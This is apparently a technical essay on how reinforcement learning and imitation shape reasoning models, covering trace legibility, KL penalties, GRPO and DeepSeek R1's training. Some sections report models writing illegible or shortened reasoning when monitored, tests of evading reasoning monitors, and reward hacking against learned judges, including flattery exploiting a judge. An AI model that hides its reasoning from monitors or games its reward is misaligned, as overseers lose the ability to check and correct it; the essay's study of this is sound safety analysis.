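| Traces imitated first | CIR after reinforcement | SR after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
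| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Across the original 40 tasks, a task's SR before reinforcement correlated with its SR afterwards (0.62). Outcome training seems to preserve informative reasoning where the model already has it, but rarely to create it.

Changing the reward is another remedy besides example traces. When the researchers added CIR or SR to the correctness reward, both measures rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have raised its SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained under a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question. Rewarding SR is stricter than DeepSeek's language reward, because English nonsense would fail. It still depends on imitation indirectly, since GPT-4o-mini was trained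 on human text and couldn't follow a trace in a private code.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models, including R1. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate reasoning models tended to write traces that were less useful to the weaker ones. The correlation was modest (−0.39) and barely changed when the researchers controlled for length.

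| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10th |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12th |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, writes concise traces with little repetition. A person might find them pleasant to read, but they seem to leave out steps that a weaker model needs. The traces from R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking are very repetitive but more useful. DeepSeek's readability fixes may have contributed to R1's third place, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate R1's traces but ranks far below R1, so copying a helpful style doesn't guarantee equally helpful content. The test used only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly, so it doesn't cover the hardest problems, where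 monitoring might matter most.

### Illegible reasoning in newer models

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes its reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, passages that are almost completely illegible. The worst passages came from a card puzzle late in training. The model would begin in ordinary language, but over a long attempt its writing would fill with invented jargon, hyphens and emojis. One extract includes rows of skulls, the German curse "verdammt" and a drawn-out scream.

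The model typically went back to normal writing shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. One would expect this if training graded its actions and replies but put little or no pressure on its notes. Other developers' models have written illegible passages too. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, recorded by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the phrase "Ear illusions" appears for no apparent reason shortly before "Now final code steps".

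Sullivan and Koller offer a theory of how this happens. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift from human language, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed body of text. A reward for correct answers alone sets no such limit, since the model can write anything in its trace as long as it answers correctly. They are clear that this makes drift possible, not inevitable. The limit for fine-tuning also depends on the text, since a model that imitates strange traces will write strangely.

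They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they infer that developers may not be able to keep frontier models' reasoning open to monitoring without hurting performance. The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose a question has two possible answers, people get it right half the time, and a model writes exactly the traces that people write. If the model's chance of answering correctly then rises from 99% to 99.9999%, its drift rises from 1.6 to 6.2, but its traces stay just as readable.

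Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come from the answers alone. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that writes such reasoning and then answers correctly must mean something different by the words. But a model could also write a correct argument that people hadn't thought of, in language they would understand.

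Their experiments test the narrower idea that drift occurs when reinforcement has to teach the model something new. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, five times each by reinforcement and five times each by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other models tried to guess each answer from parts of the trace, without seeing the question. Llama and Gemma wrote traces that were harder to follow after reinforcement than after fine-tuning. In one of these traces, a Llama model confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. Qwen's traces were about equally clear after either kind of training. It could already solve many of the problems, and most of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered.

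This fits the theory, but only one of the three models was in Qwen's position. The fine-tuned models had also just imitated tidy solutions, which may have made their traces clearer than usual, so the gap doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning reduced clarity. None of the small models became as illegible as Mythos 5 in the card puzzle.

Illegible reasoning worries developers because they read traces, or have other models read them, to catch misbehaviour. A trace's monitorability is how well it serves this purpose, which doesn't always match how easy it is to read. Mythos 5 was harder to read than its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, but generally worse at hiding its intentions from a model that monitored its reasoning. A trace can also be clear and brief but leave out what matters. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which Gizmodo quotes, reports a "substantial decrease" in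 monitorability compared with earlier models. In one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately short traces.

OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed the model to evade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

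The earlier card includes a review of Anthropic's safety findings by Mythos Preview, which lists legibility among the ways Mythos 5 had become worse. According to the review, Anthropic expected some of these regressions as a result of decisions that improved the model in other ways, but it doesn't specify which ones. If legibility was one of them, Anthropic made the opposite trade to DeepSeek, which gave up a little performance for readable traces.

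Some users have made their own fixes for dense replies. Sullivan and Koller describe instructions to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical manuals, and translators from "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's models. One translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". A badly drifted trace would be harder to translate, because the translator has to understand it first. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, even Llama models with the same base model and training questions had more trouble following one another after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

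## The KL penalty toward a reference model

DeepSeek's language reward limits one kind of drift. Many developers also use a KL penalty, which limits drift more generally by penalising the model for moving away from a frozen reference model. When reinforcement learning starts, the reference is usually a copy of the imitation-trained model, so the penalty favours policies that still write much like it. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty's coefficient and on how long developers keep the same reference.

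### The objective and its optimum

For a question $x$, a reward $r(x,y)$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, a change that adds one unit of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1.

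An exact formula gives the best policy. Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL term:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution $\pi^*$:

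$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. Real language models give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice a very unlikely response stays unlikely mainly because the policy never samples it during training.

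Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarisation and programming in which text became less fluent and less varied. They argue that even a perfect reward would not solve the problem, because a model that always wrote the single best response would still be a poor language model. The problem is milder in mathematics with a 0/1 reward, where many responses tie for the highest reward. The objective then doesn't force the policy to settle on one solution, but it doesn't reward variety either.

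### The reference model as a prior

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to add up to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, so they view reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as approximating the updated distribution.

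Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies the same Bayesian interpretation to rewards from verifiers. Fan calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood because it serves as evidence but does not come from observed data. The derivation assumes that the reference model assigns nonzero probability to every output the policy can produce. Fan also notes that practical algorithms only approximate the objective, so they may not reach its optimum.

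A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight as evidence. With a 0/1 reward, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on being right, which is what one would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. On this reading, reinforcement updates the imitation prior rather than replacing it.

Korbak and colleagues make the stronger claim that this kind of training succeeds because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Several developers have since trained strong reasoning models with no penalty, which weakens the first half of the argument. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

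### A question with a 1% success rate

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer, which start at 1 to 99, by $e^{1/\beta}$:

| β | Factor on the odds | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ | 100%, for any practical purpose |

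DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 for R1-Zero and for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. At that value, the penalty hardly limits accuracy. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 100% requires a divergence of at least $\log 100\approx 4.6$. The penalty for that minimum divergence is 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The penalty can still matter for changes that don't increase the reward. If the policy diverged from the reference by 0.1 at every token of a 10,000-token trace, the total divergence would be 1,000. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. A coefficient that small therefore does little to prevent useful changes, but it discourages needless ones much more strongly when they are spread over a long trace.

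### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), departs from this objective by putting the penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward. This keeps the calculation of scores simple, and it means that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group but not the penalty.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequence for 0/1 rewards. If the policy's current success rate is $p$, the gap between the score of a correct response and that of a wrong one is

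$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}+\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The gap is 2 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 1%. Since it is never below 2, any given $\beta$ acts like one at most half as large. For the question with a 1% success rate, $\beta=1$ would now give a first optimum of 99.6% instead of 2.7%. The 99.6% figure holds only if the group is large enough to measure the success rate accurately. In a group of 16 with one correct response, the gap is 4.1.

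When all 16 responses to a question fail, the rewards contribute nothing, but the KL penalty still applies. So on a question the policy can't yet solve, the only update GRPO makes to the content of the answer is a small pull back towards the reference model.

The second departure comes from estimating the divergence. An exact figure would require adding up every possible response, so GRPO estimates it from the tokens the policy happened to write. For a token with probability $\pi_\theta$ under the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference, the estimate is

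$$k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

$k_3$ is 0.64 if the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and 1.61 if it has lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1. The plain log ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, would give 1.39 and −1.39. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that both estimates average to the true divergence, but $k_3$ is never negative for a single token.

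Training follows the slope of this estimate, though, and the slope behaves differently from the value. Differentiating $k_3$ and averaging over the tokens $v$ that the policy might write at a given position gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\right]=-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

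GRPO subtracts the penalty, so the update raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to how often the reference model would write it. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's text would do the same. In this implementation, the KL penalty therefore adds a small amount of training to imitate the reference model at every token.

Individual updates can be erratic even when the average is not. If the policy samples a token to which it assigns a probability of 0.1% and the reference assigns 10%, the bracket equals −99, and the update strongly raises that token's probability. The calculation also assumes that the current policy wrote the samples, but DeepSeek drew 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 successive updates as the policy changed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that weights each token's estimate by the ratio of its probability under the current policy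 to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This makes the gradient unbiased, so on average the updates follow the divergence in the original objective.

### R1-Zero's moving reference

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so V3-Base could serve as the reference for only the first 400, about 4% of the run. After that, the penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to V3-Base, the model that had imitated human text.

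The formula for the optimum shows how much difference this makes. If each stretch reached its optimum, and leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, $n$ stretches would multiply the original probabilities by the same factor $n$ times:

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is the optimum of a single run with the coefficient $\beta/n$. Even with $\beta=1$, the success rate on the example question would rise from 1% to 2.7% after one stretch, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. When the reference is reset, the penalty therefore limits how fast the policy can move rather than how far.

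When the reference is replaced with the current policy, it takes on any habits the policy has picked up. This is probably one reason, besides the tiny coefficient, that the penalty didn't keep R1-Zero from mixing languages. R1's first round of reinforcement learning used the same coefficient and schedule. If its first reference was Dev1, as is usual, the penalty pulled the policy toward the style of the cold-start traces for only 400 steps. The language-consistency reward applied the same standard throughout.

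However, the imitation prior persists after the first reset because each new reference is a reweighted version of the one before. R1-Zero's last reference was therefore derived from V3-Base through a series of small changes.

### Whether to keep the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on reproducing large-scale reinforcement learning, omits the KL penalty. It argues that developers who train a model on human preferences want to adjust its behaviour without moving it far from the reference model, whereas a reasoning model has to move a long way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B to score 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many steps.

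This result shows that a model can do well without the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty lowers performance. The researchers' first attempt with ordinary GRPO scored 30%. They credit five other changes with raising the score to 50%, including looser clipping and replacing questions whose responses were all right or all wrong.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used Proximal Policy Optimization on the same base model, also without a penalty, and beat DeepSeek's run on AIME 2024 and two other tests in a tenth of the steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that the penalty noticeably limited how long responses grew in Open-Reasoner-Zero's experiments. The survey lists four more projects that dropped the penalty and did well. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and also improved substantially.

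The survey's most direct evidence against the penalty comes from Skywork-OR1, which tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero and its AIME 2024 score levelled off. The developers then trained without the penalty.

Nvidia's researchers instead kept the penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, with a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. They report that it stabilised training and kept the policy's entropy from collapsing. They think the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model, distilled from R1, could already write coherent reasoning worth preserving.

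That explanation isn't enough, because Skywork-OR1 also started from a model distilled from R1. A more promising difference is that Nvidia's researchers replaced the reference model whenever scores fell or stopped rising, because they found that the penalty came to dominate the objective as training went on. The first replacement followed a period of instability, and scores then began to improve again with the other settings unchanged.

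The resets don't isolate the effect of the reference model, because each one also cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages that set the size and direction of updates), and some coincided with new training data or more responses per question. Measuring how much the penalty contributed would require repeating the run with the optimiser resets but no penalty.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO failed without the penalty in controlled experiments with a rare reward at the end of each attempt, as its error rose during training. These models started from random parameters and had no imitation prior to protect, so the penalty was on distance from the policy that had just produced the samples. It helped by keeping the policy close to its latest data while it learned from the same samples several times. This supports limiting how fast the policy changes during training,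 but doesn't show that a policy should stay close to its starting model.

The penalty also requires a reference model that takes up as much memory as the policy and has to evaluate every response. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because its two graphics processors couldn't hold both models.

By December 2025, DeepSeek no longer treated the penalty as all or nothing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. One likely reason is that a mathematics verifier rarely rewards a bad answer, so harmful changes to the policy are less likely to raise its reward. Smaller projects in 2026 still vary in the penalty they use. For example, the language-model experiment on grade-school problems in *Target Policy Optimization* uses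 a penalty of 0.001, the same as R1-Zero's.

### What else keeps a policy near its start

Clipping does not limit how far the policy can drift from the starting model over many batches, because it compares the policy only with the version that produced the latest samples. Under *DAPO*'s upper limit of 0.28, a token whose probability rose by 28% with each batch would go from 1% to over 50% in 16 batches. R1's limit of 10 would have allowed a token to go from 1% to 11% in one batch. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate that clipping does not change the main direction of training when individual updates are small.

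Training a policy on its own samples ties it more closely to its starting point. Rad and colleagues divide the possible responses to a question into a few methods, some correct and some not, and track the probability of each during GRPO without a KL penalty. As long as the verifier is informative, the incorrect methods become less likely, and the correct method that began with the highest probability comes to dominate the other correct ones.

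Suppose the base model uses three correct methods 5%, 3% and 2% of the time, and otherwise gets the question wrong. With a very small KL penalty, the optimal policy would use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that without a penalty, the policy ends up using only the first method. Removing the penalty thus eliminates variety, but the base model's preferences still determine which method remains. Their model assumes that all correct methods earn the same reward and that making one more likely doesn't indirectly make another more likely, which need not hold in a neural network.

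Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning for teaching a model a new task. When both methods did about equally well on the task, reinforcement learning had damaged the model's earlier abilities less. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. They conclude that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward its training examples, even if they are far from what it would have produced.

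The arithmetic of the 1% question suggests why. Among all policies that always answer correctly, the closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its own correct responses, with a divergence of 4.6. Reinforcement moves the model roughly toward that policy, because it strengthens correct responses the model has already written. If fine-tuning instead taught the model to recite one 500-token solution written by someone else, and the reference typically gave each token a probability of one half, the divergence would be $500\times\log 2$, or about 347.

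This closeness is only a tendency. A policy that collapsed onto one of its own 500-token responses would be hundreds of units of KL from the reference, even though the reference might have generated that response. Reinforcement can also cause forgetting, as Yao and colleagues found when ordinary GRPO on mathematics made a model worse at general academic questions. Still, *RL's Razor* gives a reason why a reasoning model can stay close to its imitation prior without a KL penalty. At first, the model learns from samples drawn from that prior.

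### Protection against a bad reward

Developers first adopted the penalty for training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a learned judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the judge's scores kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while scores from a better judge not used in training rose and then fell. A penalty can keep the policy close enough to its starting point to prevent a serious decline, but it also limits real improvement.

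The penalty can limit how much a model exploits a judge's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Suppose a judge scores good answers 0.9 and empty flattery 1.0, and the reference model writes good answers half the time and flattery once in 10,000 responses. At the optimum, the reference model's ratio of flattery to good answers is multiplied by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, good answers remain about 1,800 times as common as flattery. With $\beta=0.01$, flattery is over four times as common as good answers, and with R1's value of 0.001, it replaces them almost entirely.

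R1's second round of reinforcement learning kept most of the settings from the first. DeepSeek warns that longer training on the helpfulness reward model could lead to reward hacking, so it used learned reward models only for the last 400 steps. Stopping early may provide most of the benefit of a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the starting model, an explicit penalty increases the reward from the imperfect reward model but not the true reward.

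Verifiers can be wrong too, especially in programming, where a faulty program may pass an incomplete set of tests. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems without a KL penalty, and in some runs they deliberately made the verifier unreliable. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate rewards. When the verifier accepted half of the correct programs and 60% of the wrong ones, the success rate fell to 0.16%.

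Their theory predicts that a penalty would have prevented complete collapse. The formula for the optimum, applied to a question with a 12.8% success rate, shows what this protection costs:

| β | Success rate with the misleading verifier | Success rate with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 28.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 99.97% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

With the misleading verifier, the success rate ends below where it started at every value of $\beta$. A large $\beta$ makes the drop smaller by limiting everything the policy learns. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for stability, not as a substitute for a good verifier.

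A penalty on each token can also affect where the policy changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied training without known answers, where a response is rewarded if it agrees with the majority of its group. Changing the reasoning incurs the penalty at many tokens, while changing only the answer incurs it at a few. Raising the probability of one answer from 10% to 90% produces a divergence of about 1.8, but a divergence of 0.01 at each of 1,000 reasoning tokens adds up to 10. If both changes earn the same reward, the penalty favours changing the answer alone.

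In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models trained on majority votes eventually gave the same answer to entirely different questions, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. The researchers then blocked updates to the answer tokens, so the model could increase its reward only by changing its reasoning. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.4 to 43.3, close to the 43.9 it reached when trained on the true answers. They also changed how the reward counted votes, which may account for part of the gain.

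A reward for correct answers prevents the worst form of this shortcut, because no single answer is right for every question. But the model still has an incentive to take the shortcut whenever it can produce the right answer without working it out. In those cases, a KL penalty may keep the trace similar to the reference model's reasoning while the answer comes to depend less on the trace.

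## Retraining large models on the outputs of reinforced models

A KL penalty uses imitation to restrain reinforcement learning. Developers also return to plain imitation by training a large model on the outputs of another model that has already been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this halfway through building R1. By 2026, DeepSeek and other developers were using a newer method, on-policy distillation, to combine several reinforced models into one.

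### The 800,000 examples

After the first round of reinforcement, DeepSeek had Dev2 answer a large set of reasoning questions several times each and kept only the correct responses, a method called rejection sampling. For questions whose answers a simple program couldn't check, DeepSeek-V3 compared each response with a reference answer. This allowed the new dataset to cover questions that the first round had left out. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

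This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, reusing part of the data it had already used to fine-tune V3. The detailed counts divide the set slightly differently, probably because the code category includes some software engineering examples that DeepSeek otherwise groups with the 200,000:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
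|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 5.9% |

The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 1/3,400 of V3-Base's pretraining text. DeepSeek also used it to train smaller models.

For some of the general tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a trace before its answer. In one example, the user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". In the trace, V3 considers sea creatures, chooses a simple rhyme scheme and plans a twist. DeepSeek wanted these traces to have short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin by working out the user's needs, including unstated ones. Human annotators checked the results. R1 therefore learned how to think about a poem largely from a chat model following DeepSeek's instructions,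 and much less from reinforcement on correct answers.

### Starting again from V3-Base

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples for two to three passes, instead of continuing to train Dev2. This produced Dev3. Because Dev2's parameters were not used again, what it had learned from reinforcement could pass to R1 only through the text that Dev3 was trained to imitate.

This loses a lot of information. Dev2 learned from both its wrong and right answers, but the dataset contains only the right ones. It also records only the tokens Dev2 wrote, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. Questions that Dev2 never solved contribute nothing, as with the correctness signal in GRPO. But starting afresh discards any unwanted behaviors that reinforcement had built into the parameters, as long as the filters keep them out of the text.

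The abilities that the dataset exercised survived well. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, four points higher than Dev2, although it had learned from Dev2's responses. This doesn't contradict the complaint that an imitator can only match its source, because filtering had improved the source. If Dev2 solved a training question half the time, half its responses were wrong, but every response DeepSeek kept was right. A perfect imitator of the kept responses would solve that question every time. (Why this resembles reinforcement is a matter for the later comparison of the two kinds of training.)

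Other scores fell between Dev2 and Dev3, from 28.2 to 24.9 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and from 91.9 to 86.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. V3, whose fine-tuning data supplied many of the general examples, scored 24.9 and 86.5 on the same tests. The similarity may be partly chance, since Dev3 did not match V3's score on every test. But it is what one would expect if Dev3 had learned mathematics from Dev2's text and how to answer factual questions from V3's data. The final round of reinforcement brought both scores back to about Dev2's level or higher.

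### From Dev2 to R1

DeepSeek then trained Dev3 with a second round of reinforcement, which produced R1. The scores at each stage show what the return to imitation and the second round contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
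| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The second fine-tuning brought its largest gain on Aider-Polyglot, 19 points, which DeepSeek credits to the added software engineering data. The company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run, and it suggests rejection sampling as one remedy for future versions. Imitation is useful here even though a verifier exists, because developers can run the slow verifier once on a batch of responses and then train on those that pass.

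In the last round, the largest gains came on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, where a language model judges the responses. Mathematics scores improved only slightly. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had compared using ArenaHard's prompt format. Part of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard could therefore come from training against a similar judge.

R1 still finished nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO 2024 and four points below it on GPQA Diamond. The second fine-tuning didn't cause these gaps, because Dev2 was even further behind on both tests. The possible causes are the same as for Dev2's lower AIME score, plus R1-Zero's higher limit on response length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled that limit to 65,536 tokens, and R1-Zero's performance and response length both jumped. In the first round for R1, the limit stayed at 32,768. We can't tell these causes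 apart from the scores. R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME, and by a wide margin in programming, so the disadvantage isn't general.

### Tasks without a reliable verifier

DeepSeek relied mainly on imitation for writing and open-ended questions because it could not build a reward for them that would stay reliable through long training. For tasks without a reliable signal, it used supervised data with human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

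When DeepSeek's researchers trained a model with the helpfulness judge, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The judge made systematic errors, and the model learned to exploit them at the expense of its reasoning. A language model could reliably check a short answer against a known correct one, but DeepSeek found that this did not extend well to long pieces of writing, which have no single correct answer.

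The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both "indispensable components" of their training. In their view, reinforcement alone risks reward hacking on poorly defined tasks, and fine-tuning alone may keep a model from finding better ways to reason. They base this judgement on experience and did not test it by training a version of R1 without one of the two. The closest test is R1-Zero, whose weak scores on following instructions and open-ended requests support the claim that fine-tuning is needed.

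DeepSeek has since extended reinforcement to more of these tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a later family of models, describes replacing the judge that outputs a single number with one that writes an evaluation against a rubric. The policy serves as its own judge, and reinforcement trains its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of varied human annotations. However, the quality of the reward then depends on the model's understanding of good writing, which it first acquired through imitation.

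### How on-policy distillation works

When DeepSeek made Dev3, Dev2 wrote the text and V3-Base imitated it. On-policy distillation reverses the roles: the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. One step of training goes like this:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at every position, computes the probability it would have given to each possible next token.
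3. Software compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's.
4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which measures the distance from the student $\pi_\theta$ to the teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

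Apart from the missing reward, this is the KL penalty with a better model in place of the reference model. Many developers estimate it from the sampled tokens alone, giving each token the score

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The score $A_t$ is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, because reinforcement learning software can use $A_t$ in place of the group score. The method still counts as distillation, since the score depends on the teacher's probabilities and not on whether the answer is right.

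Take the earlier response about multiples of 6 and 8 that counted both sets correctly but took the multiples of 48 as the overlap. GRPO gave every token in it a score of −0.58. With invented probabilities, and treating each step as a single token, a good teacher might grade it like this:

| Step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 16 multiples of 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
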